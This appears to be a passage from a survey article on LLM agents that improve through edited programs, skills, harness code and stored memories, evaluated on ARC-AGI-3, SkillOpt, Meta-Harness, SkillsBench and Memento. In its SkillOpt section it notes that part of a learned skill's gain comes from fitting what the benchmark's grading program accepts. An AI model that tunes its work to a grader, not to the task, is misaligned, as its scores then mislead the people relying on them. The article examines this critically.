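$$e_t = \text{diff}(\hat{z}_{t+1}, z_{t+1})$$

In this case the program had predicted that the obstacle would block the player, but the game ended instead. The Observer had not listed the obstacle as a separate object, and the Simulator had no rule that touching it was fatal. The harness sent the first error to the Observer, which added the obstacle to its list of objects, and the second to the Simulator, which changed its rule from "blocks" to "kills".

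The end of the game also forces a restart. Before a restart, all six agents review what happened, and the Team Leader decides whether to keep the whole workspace or wipe the notes on strategy and observation. The program itself contains the action effects that the Simulator has confirmed, so they survive even if the Team Leader wipes the notes.

A rule that every touch is fatal might be too broad, so the harness tests it by replaying earlier moves. It selects the most recent moves, moves in which something sudden happened, and moves that the programs had predicted or redrawn worst. If the player had once touched the same obstacle safely, the new rule would fail on that move. The Critic also looks for such counterexamples. Sarafian and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes all coloured blocks lethal. The Critic could challenge it by pointing to an earlier block that did no harm.

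The paper's conclusion states that the harness replays every repair "before it is accepted". But according to the appendices, replay only provides feedback, and a patch takes effect as soon as it loads and has the required functions. Failed predictions go into a ledger, which holds up to 20 entries per role for each type of error. The responsible agent sees them at every step until it fixes them or the harness trims the list. If the same failures persist, the Team Leader can return to experiments and stop relying on plans.

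That is roughly what happened in tu93. For several steps after the death, the Team Leader preferred experiments. The Simulator then refined its rule with the hypothesis that approaching the obstacle from the side had killed the player. In the team's next plan, the player went below the obstacle, stopped directly under it and entered from there, which worked.

This repair is good evidence that a frozen model can correct its program after a failure and act on the correction within one game, but it is a single example that the researchers selected. A rule about which way the obstacle was facing might have fitted the same moves, and the successful entry from below would not have ruled that out. Still, DreamTeam scored 100 percent on tu93 in both runs, so its final rules were good enough to finish all nine levels.

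### Experiments first, plans later

Until the team has a reliable program, it depends on the Transductive Explorer. The Explorer might propose pressing a blue tile once. If a door opens, the result goes to the Simulator as a new rule. If only the tile's appearance changes, the result goes to the Observer. If neither happens, a note records that the tile does nothing, so that no agent repeats the test without a reason.

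When there is little evidence, the Simulator can keep several rival hypotheses about a rule. `dynamics.py` lists them in a table with a probability for each. The harness tests each hypothesis against the stored moves and adjusts its probability according to how well it predicted them.

Once the predictions improve, the Inductive Explorer can test its tactics without acting in the real game. A tactic is a small program that picks an action for any state. The harness runs it in the simulated game, where each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, and checks whether it reaches one of the sub-goals. The Team Leader then compares these tactics with the proposed experiments. The harness does not run a tactic if the predictions have been too inaccurate.

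The Team Leader can also commit to up to 20 moves at once. When the predictions are reliable and the moves are routine, the harness carries out the whole batch without calling a language model between moves. In a more cautious mode, the Observer and Simulator check each result, and the Team Leader can cancel the remaining moves. Batches reduce the computation needed per move but don't directly affect the score, which counts moves whether or not they are batched.

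### Results and cost

Sarafian and colleagues ran DreamTeam twice on the 25 public games and reported an average score of 38.36 percent. They compared it with an agent from the company Symbolica that also divides its work among several roles and had scored 36.08 percent in a single run. DreamTeam used an average of 444 actions per game, 31 percent fewer than the 643 used by Symbolica's agent.

Part of that difference comes from levels on which Symbolica's agent spent many moves, sometimes without success. A fairer comparison covers only the 85 levels that both DreamTeam runs and Symbolica's run completed. On those levels, DreamTeam used 14.5 percent fewer actions than Symbolica's agent (49.0 per level versus 57.3). This smaller advantage still fits the idea that a team with a working simulation wastes fewer moves.

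The saving in moves required a great deal of computation. For every action in the game, the six agents together made 11.5 model calls, read 692,900 tokens and wrote 26,000. Over the 22,180 actions of both runs, this comes to

$$22{,}180 \times (692{,}900 + 26{,}000) \approx 15.9 \text{ billion tokens}$$

About 96 percent of the tokens were input. The paper gives Symbolica's total cost as about $1,005, whereas DreamTeam's default settings capped spending at $2,000 per game. Neither figure affects RHAE. An operator who pays for tokens and can easily retry actions might therefore prefer a less careful agent.

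Time also limited DreamTeam. It took an average of 205 seconds per action, and ARC Prize closes a scorecard after 24 hours, which allows about 420 actions at that speed. Several public games are longer, and in four of them the human baselines for all levels add up to more than 1,000 actions. Sarafian and colleagues are probably right that a larger time budget would have raised the score.

Time doesn't explain everything, though. Sarafian and colleagues also compared DreamTeam with a hypothetical player who completes each level in exactly the baseline number of actions. At equal numbers of actions, DreamTeam stayed ahead of this player for about five hours, by as much as 4.5 percentage points, then fell behind for the rest of the day. They attribute the later deficit to people's ability to carry mechanics from one level to the next. A person who has understood how a door works can use that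 knowledge on the next level with almost no extra effort, whereas DreamTeam rebuilds parts of its workspace. This hurts DreamTeam's score more because later levels count most.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. DreamTeam keeps its programs and level logs when it reaches a new level, so the knowledge may be saved but hard to apply to new surroundings. Or later levels may introduce mechanics that are harder to discover. An experiment could wipe the workspace at each new level and count how many more moves DreamTeam needs. If it needed hardly any more, DreamTeam would already be learning each level almost from scratch.

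### How much the comparison can show

DreamTeam leads Symbolica's agent by 2.28 percentage points. DreamTeam's two runs differed by only 0.61 points overall, but scores on individual games varied much more. Across the seven games that ran to completion both times, the average score hardly changed, but r11l rose from 47.62 to 88.62 percent and sb26 fell from 93.96 to 47.97 percent. A swing of that size in one game moves a 25-game average by 1.6 to 1.8 points. Luck of this kind presumably also raised or lowered the score of Symbolica's single run.

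The second DreamTeam run was also incomplete, because an operator stopped it while 18 of the 25 games were still in progress. The researchers counted the levels completed by then. More time could only have added levels, so stopping early didn't inflate the score. But it did make the action count too low, because those 18 games would have needed more actions. The first run, which doesn't have this problem, scored 38.06 percent with 9,789 actions, compared with 16,081 for Symbolica's agent.

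Symbolica's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while DreamTeam used GPT-5.5, a later model from another company, for two of its six roles, the Critic and the Inductive Explorer. Both roles matter for planning and for catching mistakes, so DreamTeam's better score could come from GPT-5.5 rather than from how the workspace is organised.

They also played slightly different versions of the games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), on April 14 the foundation released new versions of some games, changed the baseline from the second-best human to the median human, and raised the cap on a level's score from 1.0 to 1.15. Sarafian and colleagues count 15 of the 25 games as changed. They call Symbolica's result "protocol-matched" in the body of the paper, but in the appendix they treat scores on older versions only as context.

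The changes could have favoured either system. Total human baselines in the 15 games rose by 11.3 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that the games became longer and harder. But an agent can also use more moves for the same score when the baseline is higher. DreamTeam led by 3.42 points on the ten unchanged games, so its advantage probably didn't come from the new versions. ARC Prize estimated that its new scoring rules added about half a point to scores generally.

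A more serious gap is the lack of ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. DreamTeam combines executable predictions, replay, a critic, two kinds of exploration, seed files and a very large token budget, so it is unclear from the result which of these raised the score. The paper describes two simpler arrangements, a single agent that does everything and a modeller paired with a planner, but reports no scores for either.

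Sarafian and colleagues also report no score for the six roles with an unedited seed workspace, which would show how much the corrected rules add. Another useful test would let the roles keep notes but not write programs. If that version performed about as well as DreamTeam, executable code would not be the reason for DreamTeam's success. The tu93 repair shows that the loop can work, and the average score shows that the whole system is competitive, but without such tests we don't know how much the edited rules contribute.

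### What later models do with the same games

In May 2026, language models on their own could hardly play these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43 percent, and Sarafian and colleagues cite 0.25 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) notes that the best model on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard had still reached only 1.5 percent by June 30.

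By November the leading models had practically solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed an adapted setup for its perfect score.

Under its published policy, ARC Prize tests models in two setups, or harnesses, which differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. The standard harness has the same minimal interface for every company's models, and the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

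ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how large the effect can be. At the highest reasoning setting, this earlier version of Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the adapter, and the adapter run cost about a third less. With reasoning set to "none", the scores were 35.2 and 96.7 percent. That setting should have left little hidden reasoning to preserve, so keeping more of the conversation may account for much of the benefit.

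OpenAI had already raised the issue in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to retained reasoning and compaction. According to The Decoder, the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons required a common setup without each company's special features.

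Given these results, the scores below 1 percent for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 probably understate what those models could have done with their earlier reasoning available. The gap between those scores and DreamTeam's 38 percent is therefore a poor measure of what the edited workspace added. DreamTeam's files may have helped partly by providing continuity from one move to the next. A stronger baseline would be a single agent with retained reasoning, compaction and the same number of tokens as DreamTeam.

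They also show that a sufficiently capable model can learn an unfamiliar game mostly in context, without any saved programs. This doesn't mean context is the better place to keep what an agent learns, because the official tests don't compare the two. ARC Prize doesn't let models execute code in these tests by default, so the standard harness measures how well a model does with written notes alone. A game is also too short to test whether an agent can reuse its lessons a week later.

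ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that let it execute code in a sandbox, and the model built something much like DreamTeam's workspace. For tu93, which ARC Prize describes as a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote `maze_solver.py`, then added `combat_solver.py` and `patrol_solver.py` as it discovered more of the rules. Another program, `sync_state.py`, compared predictions with observations. This suggests that executable predictions and checks are useful to a strong model, which may not need six agents with assigned files to come up with them.

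Other developers' harnesses had already completed the public games in August 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5 from a 30 percent baseline to 100 percent. The baseline matches ARC Prize's official score for that model, which comes from the Semi-Private set, the unpublished games that the foundation uses for its leaderboard. NVIDIA states that AVO played the public set, as DreamTeam did. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so the improvement would be larger if both scores came from them, but developers can study those games and adjust their systems to them.

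*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports evidence on whether what an agent has learned can move to another model. An agent with GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels and wrote manuals. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 percent using those manuals, so knowledge in text evidently passed from one company's model to another's without any training. However, both models played the same 25 games, so the manuals may have worked as walkthroughs. A test on new games would be needed to show whether Gemini had gained anything more general.

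## Held-out tests of edited skills and harness code

A validation gate tests each edit on tasks set aside for checking and keeps only the edits that raise the score. It could reject bad patches like the one DreamTeam left in place. A gate needs many similar tasks that can be scored automatically, such as spreadsheet repairs or exam questions, and a single game doesn't provide them. Researchers can then score the finished workspace on held-out tasks that nobody used to write or choose the edits.

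### How SkillOpt edits a skill

*SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to train a single skill, a text file that the harness loads into the context before every task. A frozen target model does the tasks, and a second model, the optimiser, edits the file. The researchers divide the tasks into a training set that supplies experience, a selection set for the gate, and a test set for the final score.

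Each step begins with the target model attempting 40 training tasks using the current skill. The optimiser then reads the attempts in minibatches of eight, with failures and successes in separate groups, and looks for recurring patterns, because a single failure could look like an accident. In spreadsheet tasks, for example, a dozen attempts might fail because the agent wrote formulas into cells although the grading program reads only stored values. The optimiser uses the failures to propose corrections and the successes to propose rules that preserve what already works.

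Each proposal adds, deletes or replaces a piece of text. The optimiser merges duplicate proposals, prioritises corrections, ranks what remains and applies only the top few edits. Yang and colleagues call this limit on edits a textual learning rate. The limit starts at four edits per step and falls to two. It stops the optimiser from rewriting the whole file and losing rules that worked.

The target model then attempts the selection tasks with the edited skill. SkillOpt keeps the new version only if it scores strictly higher than the current one. Rejected edits go into a buffer along with the drop in score they caused. SkillOpt shows the optimiser this buffer for the rest of the epoch (one pass through the training tasks), which should make it less likely to repeat them.

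From the second epoch on, the optimiser also makes a slower update to account for effects that don't show up in a single batch. The target model attempts the same 20 training tasks with both the previous epoch's final skill and the current one. The optimiser sorts the results into improvements, regressions, persistent failures and stable successes, and writes guidance into a part of the skill that ordinary edits can't change. It also keeps notes on which kinds of edits have helped. A standard run lasts four epochs, and the target model receives only the best skill, not the optimiser's notes.

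### SkillOpt's results

Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt on six benchmarks with seven models, five from OpenAI's GPT series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. They also ran GPT-5.5 on five of the benchmarks inside Codex and Claude Code. They compared SkillOpt with no skill, a skill written by people, a skill that GPT-5.5 wrote in one go from a description of the task, and four automatic methods, though not every automatic method ran in every setting. SkillOpt had the best or equal-best test score in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. On average it raised GPT-5.5's score by 23.5 points in plain chat, 24.8 in Codex and 19.1 in Claude Code. The plain-chat scores, in percent, were:

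| Benchmark | Kind of task | No skill | Skill by people | Skill by a model in one go | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Short factual questions | 77.7 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Spreadsheet editing | 41.8 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA | Questions about office documents | 33.1 | 66.9 | 51.7 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA | Questions about images of documents | 78.8 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
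| LiveMathematicianBench | Multiple-choice mathematics | 37.6 | 38.4 | 40.0 | 66.9 |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a simulation | 83.6 | 91.8 | 93.3 | 95.5 |
| Average | | 58.8 | 73.7 | 66.5 | 82.3 |

The final skills for GPT-5.5 were 379 to 1,995 tokens long. SkillOpt accepted between one and four updates per benchmark, each of which could contain several edits. On the mathematics benchmark, a single accepted update produced the whole gain. Training used far more tokens, between 21 million and 214 million per benchmark.

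Much of the text in these skills describes procedures that the model could follow but didn't by default. The spreadsheet skill tells the agent to write computed values instead of relying on Excel to recalculate formulas. This instruction is useful, but part of the 38.9-point gain on spreadsheet tasks therefore comes from learning what the grading program accepts. The skill written by people had already gained 31.1 points on those tasks.

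The headline scores may also be slightly too high. On SearchQA, SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench, they match the best results from experiments with different edit budgets and schedules (87.3, 80.7 and 66.9). The results listed for the default settings are lower (87.1, 77.5 and 61.3). If the researchers chose settings by looking at test scores, up to 5.6 points of the gain came from that choice, though most of the improvement would remain.

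The ablations suggest that the slower update matters most. Removing both it and the optimiser's notes lowered the SpreadsheetBench score from 77.5 to 55.0 percent, while removing only the buffer of rejected edits lowered it to 72.9. Smaller differences are hard to interpret because the mathematics benchmark score with the default edit budget was 56.5 percent in one comparison and 61.3 in another.

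Another group has since tested SkillOpt as a baseline for its own method (Zhang and Yang, 2026, *MOSCOPT*). SkillOpt raised the average score of Qwen3.6-Plus over five benchmarks from 62.0 to 71.5 percent. Scores rose from 48.8 to 76.8 on SearchQA and from 29.9 to 45.2 on LiveMathematicianBench, but hardly changed on two tests of expert knowledge, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The test sets had only 30 to 50 questions, so the larger gains are more trustworthy than the smaller ones. The pattern is plausible, since a page of advice can improve how a model searches but can't supply much of the scientific knowledge it lacks.

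### Moving a trained skill

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a skill still helps when it is used with another model, harness or benchmark. Skills trained with GPT-5.4 raised the scores of two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, by 3.0 to 9.4 points on the same benchmarks. A mathematics skill trained on one set of olympiad problems, OlympiadBench, added 1.3 to 3.7 points on another, Omni-MATH.

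The largest gain came from using a skill in a different harness. A spreadsheet skill trained in Codex raised GPT-5.5's score in Claude Code from 22.1 to 81.8 percent, slightly above the 80.4 percent reached with a skill trained in Claude Code. The skill therefore contained more than commands for one program. But the benchmark and grader were the same in both harnesses, so a rule about stored values was equally useful in each. Transfer between olympiad benchmarks is a better test of whether lessons are general, and it produced much smaller gains.

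### Searching over harness code

SkillOpt edits only the skill. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent rewrite the harness code while the model stays frozen. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, has a folder for each earlier version of the harness, with its source code, scores and execution traces. The traces record the prompts, tool calls and outputs of every attempt.

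The agent searches these files, then writes a new harness as a single Python file. Meta-Harness checks that the program has the required interface, scores it on a set of search tasks and saves the results in a new folder for the next round. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. In one run, two early versions combined structural changes with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse. The agent suspected that the prompt was the cause, separated it from the other changes, and later made a safer addition that produced the best version of the run.

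The traces appear to be essential. In a text-classification experiment, an agent that saw only code and scores produced harnesses with a median accuracy of 34.6 percent. Adding model-written summaries raised this to only 34.9 percent, while full traces raised it to 50.0 percent. A summary can leave out the detail that explains a failure, such as an example that the harness retrieved for the wrong question.

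On held-out examples from the same three classification data sets, the chosen harness scored 48.6 percent. ACE, a hand-designed method that builds up written lessons, scored 40.9 and needed more than four times as much context. Plain in-context learning, which shows the model all the training examples, scored 40.8, almost the same as ACE. The new harness did well at predicting criminal charges and diseases but gained nothing on chemical reactions. It also scored 73.1 percent to ACE's 70.2 on nine data sets that the search had never used, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

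Lee and colleagues then searched for a way to retrieve worked examples for olympiad mathematics. On 200 new problems, the resulting harness raised five models' scores by an average of 4.7 points compared with no retrieval. The search had used one of these models to select the harness, but not the other four. The harness beat BM25, a standard keyword search, by only 1.3 points.

The best-known result is the weakest evidence of learning. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, Meta-Harness scored 76.4 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses it started from, scored 74.7 percent, a difference of one or two tasks. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness scored 37.6 percent and the next-best agent 35.5 percent. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, so neither result is held out. They checked the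 code for task-specific answers, but this can't rule out a harness that scored well on those tasks by chance.

### Why a gate can mislead

Luck has a predictable effect when someone keeps the best of several candidates. Suppose a validation set has 40 tasks and an agent solves each with a probability of 50 percent. The standard error of its score, the typical distance from the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.079$$

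or about 8 percentage points. Now suppose an optimiser writes ten edits that change nothing. The best of ten independent scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner looks about 12 points better than it is. The operator sees roughly 62 percent on the validation set and gets 50 percent on new tasks. Reducing the illusion to 3 points would take 16 times as many tasks, or 640.

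Requiring a strict improvement doesn't help much. In this example, a useless edit beats the current version in a single comparison about 46 percent of the time, and an optimiser gets many attempts.

An agent usually solves some real tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so repeated scores on the same tasks vary less than the coin-toss calculation implies. But validation sets often have fewer than 40 tasks. For LiveMathematicianBench, SkillOpt had 35 training questions, and its default split leaves about 18 for the gate.

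A noisy gate does not make a held-out score wrong, though. SkillOpt's gain of 29.3 points on that benchmark was measured on well over 100 test questions that the gate never used, and it is far too large to be luck. The risks are treating the validation gain as the result and letting useless rules accumulate because each one passed the gate by chance. A gate can also accept edits that cause harm its score doesn't measure.

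### Three optimisers on longer tasks

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* They tested SkillOpt, SkillAdam and GEPA, which evolves prompts by reflecting on logs of earlier attempts. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, the customer-service benchmark $\tau^3$-bench and AutomationBench, a set of business workflows. They were longer than most of SkillOpt's own tasks. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or GPT-6-Luna. Every run started from the same hand-written skill, which tells the agent to check its work before reporting success.

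The optimisers produced 16 new skills. On test tasks, their average success rate was 0.1 points higher than the original's, and they used about 16 percent more input tokens. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt and GEPA showed gains of 3 to 17 points on validation sets of at most 30 tasks, but the nine skills learned with that model, including SkillAdam's, averaged 1.4 points below the original on the test.

The researchers simulated each optimiser with exact copies of the original skill as candidates, to find out how much gain selection alone could produce. They estimated each validation task's difficulty from earlier attempts, drew random successes and failures for the copies, and applied the optimiser's acceptance rule. For SkillOpt and GEPA with DeepSeek, the copies matched or exceeded the reported gain in 56 to 94 percent of simulations.

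One reason was that these runs happened to compare their candidates with the lowest of the original skill's validation scores. When the simulation drew the starting score at random instead, copies matched the gains on $\tau^3$-bench only 2 to 17 percent of the time, so the edits may have improved the skill for that benchmark. But on the test, SkillOpt's skill scored 2.7 points above the original and GEPA's scored 0.9 below. Both differences were smaller than the gap of up to 4 points between the original skill's own runs.

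The higher cost was more consistent than any gain. About half of the rules that the optimisers added with DeepSeek were instructions to verify something, and none were instructions to read less. The agent took extra turns to follow the verification rules, and each extra turn sent the whole conversation to the model again. On AutomationBench, DeepSeek made more than half of its workflow changes in the same turn as another change when it used the original skill, but made nearly all of them one at a time when it used the learned skills.

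A simple improvement would be to accept an edit only if it wins again on a second validation run. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, this rule accepted 6 to 17 percent of useless edits, compared with 24 to 41 percent when a single win was enough. It kept 55 to 94 percent of edits that truly solved two more tasks. The second run adds cost, but far less than making a larger set of good tasks would.

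This study doesn't refute SkillOpt's results. Zhou and colleagues ran SkillOpt for only one pass through the training tasks in all but one case, so the slower update, which was the most valuable part in the original ablations, was hardly used. They also point out that this update adds its guidance to the skill without a validation check, whereas Yang and colleagues describe one. Yang and colleagues also measured gains over having no skill, while Zhou and colleagues measured them over a competent skill written by a person.

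The measured gain from optimising a skill depends heavily on the baseline. In a further experiment, GPT-6-Luna started on AutomationBench with a skill that read only "Solve the task." SkillOpt raised its test score from 25.0 to 43.3 percent, and GEPA raised it to 44.4 percent. The hand-written skill scored 37.2 percent before optimisation and 41 to 44 percent after it. Starting from the three-word skill, the optimisers had largely rediscovered the hand-written skill's advice, such as reading a record back before claiming to have changed it. On $\tau^3$-bench, where the three-word skill already did about as well as the hand-written one, neither optimiser improved it.

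Even a real gain may only make an agent more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tests this for Meta-Harness by comparing the initial and optimised harness on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for skills. With three attempts per task, the agent with learned skills solved 57 tasks that the original agent never solved, but failed every time on 62 that the original had solved at least once. The learned skills therefore did not increase the number of tasks the agent could solve.

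### Skills written by people and by models

An operator could also skip the optimiser and write the skill by hand, or ask a model to write it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 87 professional tasks. With skills curated by people, the average success rate over 18 combinations of model and harness rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. All 18 improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

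For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that the models wrote themselves. One session of the agent read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate compared with using no skills.

| Agent | Curated by people | Written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
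| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, partly because some of the skills contained confidently stated mistakes. Sometimes, though, the solving session never found the skills, or the writing session interfered with its work. The size of the deficit is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, cites an earlier version of the benchmark in which agents scored only 1.3 points lower with self-written skills than with none.

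Most users would probably see a smaller gain from curated skills than Li and colleagues measured. They rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, chose skills from the top quarter for quality, and gave their agents the right skills for each task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 of the same tasks and found that performance fell substantially when the agents had to decide which skills to load, and fell further when irrelevant skills were mixed in.

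Curated skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked. Comprehensive documentation added only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones.

The evidence for instruction files is weaker. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested files that describe a software project to a coding agent. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of programming problems, and on 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written such files. Files that the agents generated with their built-in commands lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant,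 but the difference between the developers' files and the generated ones was (p = 0.038).

The agents followed the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But project overviews didn't help them find the relevant code any sooner, and the extra testing and exploration raised costs by about 20 percent. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere in the project. Their main measure was whether the code passed its tests, so it didn't count benefits such as getting an agent to follow a team's naming conventions.

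In both comparisons, the models wrote their advice before attempting any task, so they had no mistakes to learn from. People contributed knowledge that the models lacked or left out. SkillOpt's results show that model-written skills can outperform human-written ones when they are developed using scored attempts. With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt's skills averaged 82.3 percent, compared with 73.7 for skills written by people and 66.5 for skills that a model wrote in one go. The hand-written ALFWorld skill raised GPT-5.5's score by 8.2 points but lowered the scores of all six other models, in one case by 16.4 points.

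## Repeated-task experiments with memories built from feedback

Skill optimisers such as SkillOpt learn from practice tasks before the agent starts real work. An agent can also learn from the work itself. After an episode (one complete task), it receives feedback, such as a customer's complaint. The model writes a lesson and the harness stores it. When a similar task comes up, a search retrieves the lesson and puts it in the model's context.

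Most of these systems judge similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The process can fail if the feedback is wrong, the model misdiagnoses its mistake, the search misses the lesson, or the model reads the lesson but doesn't change its behavior.

### Notes on strategy

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents turn their experience into short notes on strategy, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. When an agent finishes a task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The agent then writes notes about what worked or, after a failure, what to avoid. The harness adds these notes to the store without merging or deleting any. For each new task, it retrieves the notes from the most similar earlier tasks.

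The researchers tested the method on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The agents started with an empty store and did the tasks in sequence. Notes raised the success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7 to 46.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps, especially on tasks they solved. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points. Each task came up only once, so an agent couldn't improve by remembering its answer.

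Notes about failures helped too. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 46.5 percent with notes from successes alone and 49.7 percent with notes from both successes and failures. The judge was only 72.7 percent accurate on these tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 percent led to similar results. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates wrong verdicts. The results could also mean that the agents didn't depend much on the content of the notes.

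### Past cases and a trained retriever

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores the cases themselves. Each case is a triple $(s, a, r)$ of the task, the agent's plan for it, and a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The agent's planner reads a few past cases and divides the new task into parts, and its executor searches the web, runs code and opens files.

The paper describes this agent as a memory-based Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that moves between states by acting and collects rewards. It consists of states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $\mathcal{P}$, rewards $\mathcal{R}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. Memento adds a space of possible memories, $\mathcal{M}$:

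$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma, \mathcal{M} \rangle$$

In state $s$ with case bank $M$, the agent picks a case $c$ and the language model produces an action in light of it. The probability of action $a$ is therefore

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\, p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

The frozen model determines $p_{\text{LLM}}$. Learning can change only the bank, which gains a case after every task, and the retrieval policy $\mu$, which assigns a probability to each case. In the general theory, the best retrieval policy is

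$$\mu^*(c \mid s, M) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^*(s, M, c)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{c' \in M} \exp\left(Q^*(s, M, c')/\alpha\right)}$$

where $Q^*$ is the long-run value of retrieving a case and $\alpha$ sets how much the agent varies its choice.

The system that the researchers built is simpler. It treats planning as a single step, so $Q(s, c)$ is just the estimated probability that the agent will succeed if it sees case $c$. A small neural network makes the estimate, and the system trains it with the loss

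$$-r \log Q(s, c) - (1 - r) \log\left(1 - Q(s, c)\right)$$

If the network gives a case a 90 percent chance of helping, the loss is 0.11 if the agent succeeds and 2.30 if it fails. After a failure, training lowers the estimate for similar pairs. The planner then gets the cases with the highest estimates. A second version has no trained retriever and picks the cases whose tasks are most similar to the new one.

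Memento's best-known result is 87.88 percent on the validation questions of GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools. A question counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and the agent had built its memory during three passes over the same questions. On GAIA's separate test questions, it scored 79.40 percent using the cases stored in memory from the validation questions.

Comparisons with and without cases are more informative. Across seven question-answering datasets, cases raised the average F1 score (the overlap between an answer and the reference) from 59.9 to 66.6. In another experiment, the agent collected cases on four of the datasets and gained 4.7 to 9.6 points on the other three, which is good evidence that old cases can help with new questions.

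The evidence that the agent keeps improving as cases accumulate is much weaker. The researchers ran three versions through five rounds on the same collection of datasets, with these accuracies in percent:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 5 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 78.65 | 84.47 | 5.82 |
| Most similar cases | 79.84 | 84.85 | 5.01 |
| Cases chosen by the trained retriever | 80.46 | 85.44 | 4.98 |

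The version without cases improved the most, although Zhou and colleagues present the rising curve as a sign of learning from memory. Something else about the repeated rounds must have caused most of the improvement. The benefit of having cases shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0, and the trained retriever ended only 0.6 points ahead of retrieval by simple similarity.

The paper also reports that Memento beat DeepResearcher, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, by 66.6 to 51.8 on F1. But DeepResearcher used a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas Memento used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and scored 59.9 even without any cases. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether memory works better than training.

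### Executable skill folders

*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a successor system, stores skills instead of cases. A router picks a skill folder for the task, and the agent follows it. A judge then compares the result with the correct answer. If the agent failed, a model reads the record of the attempt, identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites that skill's files. If a skill keeps failing, the system redesigns it or writes a new one. The system also generates a test case for each edited skill and restores the old version if the new one fails.

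The researchers compared this system with a version that could retrieve and run skills but couldn't improve them. Both used Gemini 3.1 Flash. On 342 unseen questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the full system scored 38.7 percent and the restricted version scored 17.9 percent. The agent often reused a skill from one biology question on another.

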